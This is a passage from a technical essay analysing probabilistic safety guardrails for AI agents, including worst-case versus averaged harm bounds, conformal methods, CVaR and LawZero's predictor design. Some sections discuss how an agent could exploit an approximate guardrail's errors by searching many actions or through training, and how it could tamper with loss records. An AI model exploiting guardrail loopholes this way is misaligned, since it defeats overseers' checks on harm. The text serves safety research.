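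Uneventful experience steadily raises λ but does not make the β-pessimistic agent less wary of unprecedented events. λ also rises if someone hides the losses or the agent tampers with the record of them.

The safe setting may not exist either. Lekeufack and colleagues say that establishing one requires knowledge of the particular problem. In their experiment, standing still was not always safe for the robot, because pedestrians sometimes walked into it. They defend the method as a remedy for imperfect predictions. They argue that many systems don't need predictions that cover every outcome at once, since only some errors affect the decision.

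Holding an average too close to its target can also do harm. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyzes this problem for prediction ranges. Suppose a method has exactly a 10% chance of error at each of 10,000 steps. By chance alone, its number of errors typically differs from 1,000 by about 30. A method that must always stay within five errors of the target has to compensate for luck, by making its ranges too wide after an unlucky run and too narrow after a lucky one. With a constant η, the conformal update keeps making these corrections indefinitely, even if nothing in the world changes.

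Gui and colleagues prove that the extra penalty disappears, up to a constant factor, if the permitted deviation in the number of errors grows at least as fast as √T. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when necessary to stay within the limit. Over a million steps, its accumulated deviation from the correct error probability is on the order of 1,000. Adjusting λ by smaller and smaller amounts would meet the same limit, but with an accumulated deviation on the order of 32,000.

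### Deciding whom to treat

When a bad decision can't be undone, designers may be able to calibrate caution on earlier cases before deployment. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) does this for decisions about whom to treat. A treatment harms someone who has a bad outcome with it but would have had a good one without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so even past data don't show who was harmed.

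For a randomized experiment in which half the participants received the treatment, the method works as follows:

1. It uses part of the data to predict everyone's outcome with and without treatment. From these predictions it computes a score, the expected benefit divided by the highest probability of harm that the predictions allow.
2. In the rest of the data, it marks people as possibly harmed if they did badly with treatment or well without it.
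3. It keeps only the treated or only the untreated people of each type, whichever group gives the tighter limit on harm.
4. For a new person, it counts the possibly harmed people whose scores are at least as high, adds one, and divides by the number of people kept plus one.
5. It treats the new person if the result is at most α and the predicted benefit is positive. In this method, α is the target harm rate, not a plausibility threshold.

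With 399 people kept and a target of 2.5%, the method treats someone only if at most nine possibly harmed people have scores as high as theirs, since (9 + 1)/400 = 0.025.

Jin and Egami prove that the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed is at most α. If we knew who was really harmed, this would follow because a new person from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the people kept. Marking too many people as possibly harmed only raises the count and makes treatment rarer, so the bound still holds. The guarantee holds for any finite sample and doesn't require accurate predictions, although poor predictions make the decisions less useful. The computation for each new person is a single count.

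In simulations with a target of 10%, the method kept the harm rate close to the target in all four settings, while three alternatives greatly exceeded it. Jin and Egami also used data from an experiment by Costello and co-authors, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Here, harm means that someone's belief ended at 50 or above on the study's scale after the AI's arguments but would have ended below 50 without them. The target was 2.5%, and the test group had 667 people.

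| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Belief below 50 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, maximizing benefit | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, maximizing number treated | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The conformal policies kept most of the benefit. Their harm rates are deliberately overestimated, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the experiment alone doesn't establish that the true rates are below 2.5%, and the assurance that they are comes from the theorem.

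The theorem requires new people to come from the same population as the data, and it limits harm only on average. An overall harm rate of 2.5% could mean a rate of 25% in a tenth of the population and zero in the rest. Jin and Egami reply that designers can calibrate separately within each group and reweight the data if new people differ in known characteristics. Without a randomized experiment, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if at least one of two models is correct, the model of who received treatment or the model of outcomes. In a simulation designed to make both models wrong, the harm rate moderately exceeded the target.

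## The case for averaging over hypotheses instead of taking the worst

An agent that maximizes expected utility needs no separate safety rule if its utilities already reflect how bad each outcome is. It weighs a disaster by its probability and severity, compares the result with the potential gains, and can calculate the value of further information. A worst-case rule uses less of what the agent knows because it ignores the relative plausibility of the hypotheses in its set.

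### Pricing harm and valuing information

In the three-hypothesis example, suppose acting causes a loss of L under hypothesis C, whose weight is p. Acting then pays 10(1 − p) − pL on average, which is more than the 5 for waiting when

p < 5 / (L + 10)

The limit is 0.016 for a loss of 300, as found earlier, and 0.000005 for a loss of a million. The averaging agent therefore considers less probable hypotheses as the stakes rise, whereas designers who use β or α fix the cutoff in advance.

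Averaging works only if the designers specify the true size of the loss from harm. If they enter 300 for a loss of a million, the agent acts when it should wait. Averaging also avoids the search for an extreme hypothesis, except when the stakes are so high that a very improbable one determines the decision.

The two kinds of agent also value information differently. Suppose the agent can pay 1 for a harmless test that reveals whether C is true, then decide whether to act or wait. The averaging agent expects 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 4 = 8.95 with the test and 6.9 from acting without it, so it buys the test and would pay up to 3.05. The agent at β = 0.995 has C in its set. Under C, testing and then waiting yields 4, while waiting without the test yields 5. This agent therefore refuses the test at any price above zero and keeps waiting, even though there is a 99% chance that the test would show acting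 to be safe.

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of an averaging agent, because the agent can always ignore it. But in the earlier two-coin example, an agent that updated every prior in its set would have paid not to hear whether the coins matched.

### Planning over future beliefs

To value information over many steps, an agent has to foresee how its beliefs will change. Bayes-adaptive planning makes the belief part of the state. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state combines the ordinary state s with the history h of everything observed so far. The history determines the posterior, so the probability of the next state is

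P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ_g w(g | h) · P_g(s′ | s, a)

The agent knows everything on the right side, so it has turned a problem with an unknown model into a larger problem with a known one. Dynamic programming can in principle solve this larger problem.

Suppose a familiar machine pays 5 per step. An untried machine pays 10 every time with probability 0.4 and otherwise always pays nothing. With one step left, an agent that averages over the two possibilities values the untried machine at 4 and chooses the familiar one. With two steps left, it can try the new machine and go back if it gets nothing, which yields 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 on average, compared with 10 from using the familiar machine twice. The agent explores because its plan takes into account what it will learn from the first step. A worst-case agent that considers both possibilities values this plan at only 5, so it never tries the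 new machine.

The exact calculation requires a lot of computation because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, histories of ten steps.

Arthur Guez and co-authors made the method usable with Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP), which they introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). It builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones:

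1. It draws a model from the current posterior.
2. It simulates a future in that model. At each history in the tree, it favors actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. When the simulation leaves the tree, a simpler learned policy finishes it.
4. It updates the average return of every action along the path, then starts again with a new model.
5. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return, observes the result and updates its real posterior.

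Updating the posterior at every point in the tree is too slow for most priors, so BAMCP draws a model only at the start of each simulation, a technique called root sampling. The averages are still correct because simulations reach a history more often under models that make it more likely. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time. Among the simulations that begin with heads, about 62% use the biased coin, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this in general, using the fact that the choice of action at each history does not depend on which model the planner drew.

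*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. Rigter and colleagues used 25,000 simulations per step after the first step. With that many, a hypothesis of weight 0.00005 has a 29% chance of not being sampled in a given step.

### Averaging only the worst part of the posterior

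Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. At tail share κ, it is the average payoff over the least favorable κ of the posterior weight. In the three-hypothesis example, the least favorable 5% consists of C, which has 1%, and another 4% in which acting pays 10. The CVaR of acting is therefore

(0.01 × (−300) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −52

It also equals the lowest average that an imagined opponent could produce by multiplying each weight by at most 1/κ.

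| Tail share κ | Highest weight the opponent can give C | CVaR of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 6.9 | Act |
| 0.7 | 0.014 | 5.6 | Act |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 3.8 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | −52 | Wait |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | −300 | Wait |

At κ = 1 the rule is ordinary averaging, and at κ = 0.01 it already gives the pure worst case. The agent switches from acting to waiting at κ = 0.62.

Under the β rule, the agent can ignore an enormous loss or give up a likely gain to avoid a trivial loss. With CVaR at κ = 0.05, it does neither in this example. If the loss under C is a million, the CVaR of acting falls to about −200,000 and the agent waits. If acting under C yields 4, the CVaR is 8.8 and the agent acts.

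CVaR also provides a guarantee if κ is small enough. When the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of at least κ, the opponent can put all the weight on it, so the CVaR can't exceed the policy's true value. By the martingale bound, κ = δ · w(t) is small enough with probability at least 1 − δ, where w(t) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For δ = 0.05 and w(t) = 0.001, κ is 0.00005, so the agent again has to find very rare hypotheses. CVaR is much easier to estimate with a moderate κ. The k-of-N rule from *Learning to Be Cautious* is a sampled version of CVaR with κ = k/N.

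Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return instead of to each hypothesis's expected payoff, which also protects the agent against bad luck when the hypothesis is known. In the earlier case of a single hypothesis with a 1% chance of −300, the CVaR over hypotheses is still 6.9, but the CVaR of the return at κ = 0.05 is −52. They prove that the opponent can divide its budget between the two kinds of uncertainty. At κ = 0.05, for example, it can make a bad model four times as likely and an accident within that model five times as likely.

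Their planner treats this as a game against the opponent and includes the remaining budget in the state. It can't use root sampling, because the opponent's options at each point depend on the exact transition probabilities there. It must therefore compute a posterior throughout the tree, which rules out complicated priors. In a six-round betting game, it took 18 or 79 seconds per episode, depending on κ, while an approximate dynamic program needed 8,620 seconds to converge. In a driving task, it took roughly three times as long as BAMCP.

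*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the risk measure at every step, inside the Bellman equation. As with rectangularity, this makes planning easier because the opponent chooses separately at each step. It also has a similar drawback, which is that the agent can become more cautious than κ suggests. At κ = 0.05, the opponent can multiply one hypothesis's weight by 20 at one step and a different hypothesis's weight by 20 at the next.

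### A predictor trained to match the posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues base a guardrail on an average over the whole posterior. They developed the design at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. The design's central part, a trained network Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the exact posterior probability P(y | x).

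The design requires a training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes, and it forbids rewarding the network for the effects of its answers. The training data also separate facts from reports. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat enters the data as "this source made this claim", so a thousand such pages teach the network about their authors without making the claim a fact. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) adds that the component that generates hypotheses can be misleading or self-serving, as long as a neutral estimator judges those hypotheses.

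Since Q only approximates the posterior, Bengio and colleagues define a kind of error that matters especially for safety. At level ρ, Q fails on a query if

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P(y | x) > ρ

or if it makes the mirror-image error near 1. At ρ = 0.1, the network fails if it puts the probability of harm below 5% when the exact posterior puts it above 10%. Q is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which it fails tends to zero as training continues. The standard of comparison is the posterior average. If that average is 0.012 and the true hypothesis predicts harm with probability 0.9, an answer of 0.012 counts as correct.

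They also propose a margin for approximation error. Suppose designers know that Q is within 0.005 of the exact posterior, except with some small probability. To keep the exact probability of harm below 0.02, the designers should accept an action only if its probability of harm under Q is below 0.015.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), after releasing an answer with the log-odds after abstaining. A tenfold increase in the odds adds 2.3, whether they start at one in a million or one in a hundred, so the guardrail can react to a small absolute increase in the risk of a rare catastrophe. But this also makes it more sensitive to small errors in probability. In the earlier example, harm had probability 0.012 after an action and 0.001 after abstaining, a log-odds difference of 2.5. If Q estimates these probabilities as 0.007 and 0.002, both errors are within 0.005, but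 the difference drops to about 1.3. With a threshold of 2, the guardrail would allow an action that it would have blocked using the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold should be conservative enough to allow for estimation error, but they leave measuring that error to future work.

### Which parts of the safety case are proved

The argument combines theorems with assumptions that the theorems need.

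| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Q converges to the exact posterior on typical queries | Assumed |
| Q is epistemically cautious | Proved from that convergence |
| Decisions with a margin agree with the exact posterior | Argued, given a bound on the error |
| Training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors by at most a fixed factor | Assumed |
| The chance of training a dangerous predictor is below a stated bound | Proved from that factor |
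| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment | Assumed |

Convergence needs its own assumption because training may not reach the best solution, even when there is only one. Given convergence, epistemic caution follows because every failure at level ρ involves an error of more than ρ/2, and by assumption the share of queries with errors that large tends to zero.

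That share depends on how often each query comes up in use. If the network fails on one query in a million and answers a billion queries, it fails about a thousand times. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, Q may be overconfident on some rare queries.

The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by their training loss and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. If training multiplies the dangerous share in each group by at most C_bad, the chance is at most C_bad · R. For example, if R is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

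Neither number can be computed directly in practice. The argument for a small R is that a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, though the theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. Adversarial testing could disprove a claim that R is small but could not prove it.

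The last assumption in the table is necessary because small risks can accumulate. If each release may add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the increases add up, a thousand releases could add 10.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

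### Compared with the worst-case guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and Fornasiere also helped develop the earlier worst-case guardrail. The newer guardrail needs only two estimates from Q for each decision. It does not require searching for a cautious hypothesis or guessing the prior weight of the true one, but it loses the earlier guardrail's bound on harm under the true hypothesis.

A system could also combine the designs. Q accepts any statement as context, so designers could use it to estimate the probability of harm if hypothesis C is true. The component that proposes explanations could then search for the plausible hypothesis under which harm is most probable, though the search isn't guaranteed to find it.

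### What an average can hide

Bengio and colleagues used the example of a committee to argue for the worst-case guardrail, since the member who is right about a danger may be outvoted. In the table of harm forecasts, the average is about 0.012 even if C is true and the real probability of harm is 0.9. A guardrail that rejects actions only when the average exceeds 0.05 would allow this action, however accurately it computed the posterior.

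The average still gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm, and finding this limit takes no search. By the same reasoning as in Proposition 4.3, the true probability of harm is at most the average divided by δ · w(t), with probability at least 1 − δ. If A, B and C were the only hypotheses from the start and had equal prior weights, the limit would be 0.70 at δ = 0.05.

With more hypotheses, the limit soon becomes useless. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001, the average probability of harm must be below 0.000005 to keep the real probability below 10%. Hypothesis A, the least alarming of the three, predicts harm with probability 0.001, so the averaging guardrail would reject the action even if B and C had been ruled out. A worst-case guardrail would accept it in that case. An averaging guardrail may therefore have to be far stricter than a worst-case one to give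 the same guarantee.

Someone who favors averaging can reply that no such guarantee is necessary. If the weights are accurate, hypotheses like C are true about one time in a hundred, and the average already accounts for the harm they cause. But this relies on accurate weights for rare hypotheses, and those weights are the hardest to check against experience. Suppose C deserves a weight of 0.02 in the original decision problem, but a poor prior gives it 0.002. The averaging agent then values acting at 9.4 instead of 3.8, so it acts when it should wait. An agent at β = 0.999 includes C in its set at either weight, so it waits.

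## Whether a safety bound survives approximation and a wrong hypothesis class

A tenfold error in the weight of hypothesis C misled the averaging agent but not the pessimistic one. A larger error would have misled both. If the prior had given C a weight of 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the pessimistic agent at β = 0.999 would have left C out of its set and acted.

A safety bound can fail in practice in three ways. The agent's posterior weights may be wrong, it may have accurate weights but fail to find an alarming hypothesis, or its class may not contain the true hypothesis. More computation can help with the first two problems but not the third. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. The calculations below apply their published proofs to wrong weights and missed hypotheses, but Bengio and colleagues do not state these results themselves.

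### Wrong weights

Let q(h) be the agent's estimate of the posterior weight of hypothesis h, and suppose every estimate is within a factor κ of the exact weight. (Here κ measures error and has nothing to do with the tail share in CVaR.) The proof of Proposition 4.3, the weaker harm bound, uses only one fact about the true hypothesis t: except with probability δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ · w(t). Its estimated weight is then at least δ · w(t)/κ, so

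true probability of harm ≤ κ · max_h [ q(h) · harm(h) ] / (δ · w(t))

The agent can therefore repair the bound by multiplying it by κ. In the table of harm forecasts, the exact bound was 0.54 with only three hypotheses from the start and δ = 0.05. If the agent underestimates the weight of C by half, it computes 0.27, and multiplying by κ = 2 restores 0.54. If it overestimates the weight by a factor of two, it computes 1.08, and multiplying by κ gives 2.16. The repaired bound is valid in both cases, but it can be up to κ² times the exact one.

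For Proposition 4.5, which takes the highest forecast in a set of plausible hypotheses, the agent instead has to lower the threshold α below δ · w(t)/κ. With δ = 0.05, w(t) = 0.001 and κ = 10, the limit on α falls from 0.00005 to 0.000005, and the largest possible set grows from 20,000 to 200,000 hypotheses. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter's agent has to make 1 − β smaller by a factor of κ. Both agents keep their guarantees but have to take into account more hypotheses that overstate the danger.

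It is hard to guarantee a small κ because errors multiply. Suppose the agent may miscalculate each observation's probability by 1%. After n observations, the likelihood of each hypothesis and the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule may each be off by a factor of 1.01ⁿ. κ can then be as large as 1.01²ⁿ, which is about 7 after 100 observations and about 400 million after 1,000.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives a general bound for errors in the prior, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. If the prior changes by d, the posterior changes by at most 2d/Z, where Z is the prior average of the likelihood, scaled so that the best-fitting hypothesis has likelihood 1. Suppose one of a thousand equally weighted hypotheses fits the data far better than the rest. Z is then about 0.001, so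 the bound allows the posterior to change up to 2,000 times as much as the prior. Deleting the best hypothesis would change the prior by only 0.001 but the posterior almost completely, so the large factor reflects a real danger. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, give lower bounds showing that sensitivity generally does increase as the posterior concentrates.

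### When only the total error is small

Many approximations have a limit on their total error but no separate limit on the error in each weight. Let ε be the total variation distance between the estimated and exact posteriors. The estimated weight of the true hypothesis can then be as low as δ · w(t) − ε. The following table again uses δ = 0.05 and w(t) = 0.001.

| Total error ε | Lowest estimated weight of the true hypothesis | Effect on the weaker bound |
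|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00004 | Grows by 25% |
| 0.00004 | 0.00001 | Grows fivefold |
| 0.00005 or more | 0 | Void |

An approximation with a total error of 0.001, which is excellent by most standards, could still delete twenty hypotheses that each have a weight of 0.00005. If one of them is true, neither bound limits the real probability of harm.

The same approximation changes the posterior average probability of harm by at most 0.001, which a margin like the one in LawZero's design can absorb, so the averaging guardrail tolerates this kind of error if designers need only that average. If they divide the average by δ · w(t) to bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, an error of 0.001 becomes 20.

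The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation, the reverse of what variational methods usually minimize, is infinite if the approximation deletes a hypothesis. But it can stay small when the approximation severely underestimates a hypothesis's weight. For example, dividing a weight of 0.00005 by 1,000 adds only about 0.0003 to the divergence. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) warn about a related problem in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They suggest that if an agent uses each approximate posterior from MCMC as its next prior, convergence in total variation would not be enough to keep the results stable.

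### Missing the worst hypothesis

Suppose next that the weights are exact but the search for the worst plausible hypothesis may miss it. The agent only needs to find the true hypothesis, or any that predicts at least as much harm. If the search misses the true hypothesis with probability at most η, the bound for that decision holds with probability at least 1 − δ − η.

The chance of missing a hypothesis at least once grows with the number of decisions. The 60,000 draws from the earlier example leave a 5% chance of missing a hypothesis of weight 0.00005. If the agent draws a new sample of this size at each of 25 steps and the weight stays the same, the chance that it never misses the hypothesis is only 28%. Roughly doubling the draws, to about 124,000 per step, would reduce the chance of any miss over the 25 steps to 5%.

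### How good are approximate posteriors?

For neural networks, researchers often compare approximations that need little computation with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make larger moves. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that HMC runs published by Izmailov and co-authors in 2021 confirm that these approximations often differ substantially from the HMC reference posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) suggests that one cause is that many common methods approximate the posterior around a single peak, although neural networks have many separate groups of settings that fit the data well. Ensembles predict better than these methods, but an ensemble of ten networks can represent at most ten peaks.

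*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment of simple variational approximations. In its experiments on networks with a single hidden layer, HMC beat them only on accuracy. The paper disputes that HMC is a gold standard and reports that HMC's running time becomes burdensome even for slightly deeper networks.

Designers can also make an ensemble resemble the posterior more closely, for example by perturbing the data for each network and pulling the network toward a random draw from the prior. According to *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026), the spread of the networks then matches the posterior exactly for linear models with Gaussian noise. In other cases, it only resembles the posterior.

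These comparisons matter most for averages, because their usual measures, such as predictive accuracy and calibration, barely change when a rare hypothesis disappears. For example, a coverage test counts how often a 95% interval contains the truth, and an approximation can pass it even after losing every hypothesis of weight 0.00005. To check directly that events with this probability happen as often as predicted, researchers would need about 60,000 test problems to expect to see even three of them.

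A long HMC run has the same limitation. Even 10,000 independent draws have only a 39% chance of including a given hypothesis of weight 0.00005. The tests of amortized inference described earlier share this weakness. The evidence gives some support to using approximations for averages, but it does not show whether they are good enough for the worst-case bounds.

### When the agent looks for errors

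Proposition 4.5 holds for all actions at once, because whether it fails depends on the weight of the true hypothesis, not the action. An agent facing an exact guardrail can therefore search through any number of actions without finding an exception. An approximate guardrail can lose this property if its errors differ between actions.

Even if a guardrail stops 99.9% of randomly chosen harmful actions, an agent that can choose among 10,000 harmful actions with high rewards will almost certainly find one that passes. Training can produce the same result without deliberate search, because it reinforces actions that get past the guardrail and earn more reward. Bengio and colleagues ask how designers could ensure that the agent has not learned to find such loopholes, but offer no solution.

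A safety margin is one possible correction, and it works if the designers can bound the estimator's error for every action the agent might find. A low error rate on typical queries is not enough, because the agent's proposals are not typical. The newer guardrail's result on epistemic caution concerns the share of queries on which the predictor fails, so it doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation.

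Another option is to test every action against the same set of sampled hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is in the set and the guardrail computes each forecast exactly, the bound holds for every action. A network that generates hypotheses that predict harm from each proposed action needs far fewer samples, but its mistakes can depend on the action, and the agent could exploit that.

Designers can also limit the agent's search. If the agent is at most k times as likely as a trusted policy to take any given action, it exploits the guardrail's errors at most k times as often as that policy would run into them by accident. The imitator by Cohen and colleagues has this property with k = 1 + θ_t, where θ_t is its probability of asking for help. But an agent with a small k can't do much better than the trusted policy.

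### Closest to the truth, but wrong about harm

If the true hypothesis isn't in the class, the martingale argument no longer applies. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues suggest replacing the true hypothesis with the hypotheses that have the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The total weight of these hypotheses tends to 1. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) reviews similar results for models with continuous parameters and notes that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally don't correct a misspecified model.

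The fallback compares the cautious hypothesis with one of the closest hypotheses. It doesn't bound harm in the real world, because a hypothesis can predict most observations well and still be badly wrong about a rare danger. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian model that eventually learns the correct mean and standard deviation of the data. The model assigns a probability of about two in a billion to an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can assign it a probability of 1 in 36, about 14 million times as high. They call this comparison almost perversely extreme, since even moderate amounts of data would reveal the difference, but add that it may be hard to detect a distribution that looks Gaussian near the center and has heavier tails.

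Additional data can even remove the hypothesis that is right about harm. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one in 10,000 observations, and the true probability of harm in it is 0.9. One hypothesis gives harm a probability of 0.001 there but predicts everything else perfectly, so its divergence from the truth is about 0.0006 per observation. A second hypothesis is right about harm in that situation but slightly wrong about ordinary observations, and its divergence is 0.001 per observation. After a million observations, the second hypothesis typically has a weight below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for any practical value of α to keep it in the set.

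When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one of them. In an example by Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the prior gives weight only to two hypotheses that are biased by the same amount in opposite directions. If these give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of their weights by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one hypothesis about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as the other. Even so, which hypothesis is more probable keeps changing forever. At α = 0.00005, the plausible set contains both hypotheses only about 20% of the time after 10,000 tosses, so a warning based on one of them can disappear by chance.

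A stricter kind of closeness preserves the bound. Suppose some hypothesis h in the class gives every possible history at least 1/C of its real probability. Any event is then at most C times as likely in reality as under h, so the weight of h falls below δ · w(h) with probability at most C · δ. If the predictions of h agree with reality to within 1% at every step, C is about 2.7 after 100 steps and 21,000 after 1,000. Designers could allow for this by choosing a smaller δ, at least for short deployments. The harm forecasts of h must also be accurate, or the bound covers only the harm that h predicts.

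### Tempered posteriors

Misspecification also makes a posterior overconfident. Suppose a model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. Its 95% interval for the mean then contains the true mean only 67% of the time, even with large amounts of data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, before multiplying it by the prior:

w_η(h | D) ∝ w(h) · P_h(D)^η

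In this example, η = 0.25 doubles the interval's width and restores 95% coverage. Jewson describes several ways to set the exponent, including choosing it for correct coverage in repeated samples. He notes that a single exponent generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that an ordinary posterior can fail in a worse way than becoming overconfident in the closest hypothesis. In their main experiment, an agent predicts a number from up to 50 or 100 input variables, of which only four matter. Half the data points are exactly zero, and the other half have extra noise. The models are all wrong because they assume the same noise for every data point, but one of them still makes the best possible predictions as measured by squared error.

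The ordinary posterior puts most of its weight on models with far too many variables and predicts badly, even though the zeros lie exactly where the best model predicts. These models all make the same prediction at the zeros but differ elsewhere. A mixture of them can therefore imitate uneven noise, which no single model can represent, and Bayes' rule favors them because the mixture gives better probability forecasts. The posterior eventually recovers, but it needs much more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that it might never recover with infinitely many variables, though their experiments don't prove this.

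Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. It tries values from 1 down to 1/256 and picks the one whose tempered posterior yields models that would have best predicted each next observation. In a similar example with 100 data points, it chose about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. It did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct.

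A theorem guarantees that SafeBayes approaches the distribution in the class closest to the true one if the prior gives enough weight to its neighborhood and the ratios between the models' predicted probabilities are bounded. The theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors so far, rather than to the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen call the averaging awkward and suspect it is an artifact of the proof.

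Tempering doesn't weaken the original safety bound when the true hypothesis is in the class. The inverse of the true hypothesis's tempered weight is

Σ_h [ w(h)/w(t) ] · [ P_h(D)/P_t(D) ]^η

Each likelihood ratio is a martingale when t is true. Raising it to a power η below 1 gives a quantity that cannot rise on average, so the earlier proof still works with the same α. However, learning is slower and the set is larger. At η = 0.5, the weights in the three-hypothesis example change from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

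Tempering helps less when the hypothesis class is misspecified. In the rare-danger example, the hypothesis that is right about harm would still have a weight below 10⁻⁴⁰ at η = 0.4. Tempering slows the rate at which such hypotheses lose weight but doesn't prevent the loss. SafeBayes, too, is designed to find the closest distribution, not the one that is right about harm.

### Bayesian brittleness

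Owhadi and colleagues show that how one measures distance determines whether it is enough for the class to contain a hypothesis extremely close to the truth. Bayesian inference is stable in problems with few possible outcomes. In their example, a bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. After ten heads in a row, the probability of having picked the coin that always lands heads is about 0.91, and an agent that thought there were only 100 coins would get almost the same answer.

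With a very precise sensor, each exact reading has a tiny probability under every hypothesis, so changing a hypothesis by that tiny amount can make the reading almost impossible. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with two models of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The models are the same except in a narrow interval around 0.5, where the second model makes a reading a billion times less likely unless its parameter is at least 0.999. After a single reading of 0.5, the estimated mean is 0.5 under the first model and close to 1 under the second.

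Their first theorem generalizes this example. However small a change in total variation one allows, if the measurement is precise enough, some change of that size can move the estimate to either end of the range that the original prior allowed. This holds for any number of observations.

Their second theorem concerns designers who specify only finitely many features of the prior, such as how the first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on) are distributed. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) quantifies the result. If designers fix only the distribution of the mean, so that its prior estimate is 0.5, a single reading with a precision of one millionth can raise the estimate to at least 0.90 under some permitted prior. If they fix the distribution of the first five moments, the formula gives the same result only at a precision of about 10⁻²³. More information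 about the prior can therefore restore stability at a fixed precision.

One objection is that these priors are unrealistic because someone has to design them around the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that every worst-case analysis of priors works this way. They also limit how much the models may disagree about the probability of the data. In one example, the highest prior estimate of a quantity is 0.5. If the probability each model gives the data may range from half to twice a reference value, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8, and with a factor of ten it is 0.99. If the models must all give the data the same probability, no one can manipulate the estimate, but the agent can't learn anything either. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

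Sprungk traces the first brittleness theorem to the choice of distance. Total variation adds up the differences over all possible readings, so a model can be close overall and still be completely wrong about the reading that occurred. Limiting the prior-averaged difference at every possible reading restores stability, because the posterior then changes by at most a constant times that limit. But the constant again grows as the average probability of the data shrinks.

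*Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) points out that brittleness arises as measurements become infinitely precise. Coarser data might therefore help, though the paper described this as a topic of current research. Owhadi and colleagues themselves suggest coarser models.

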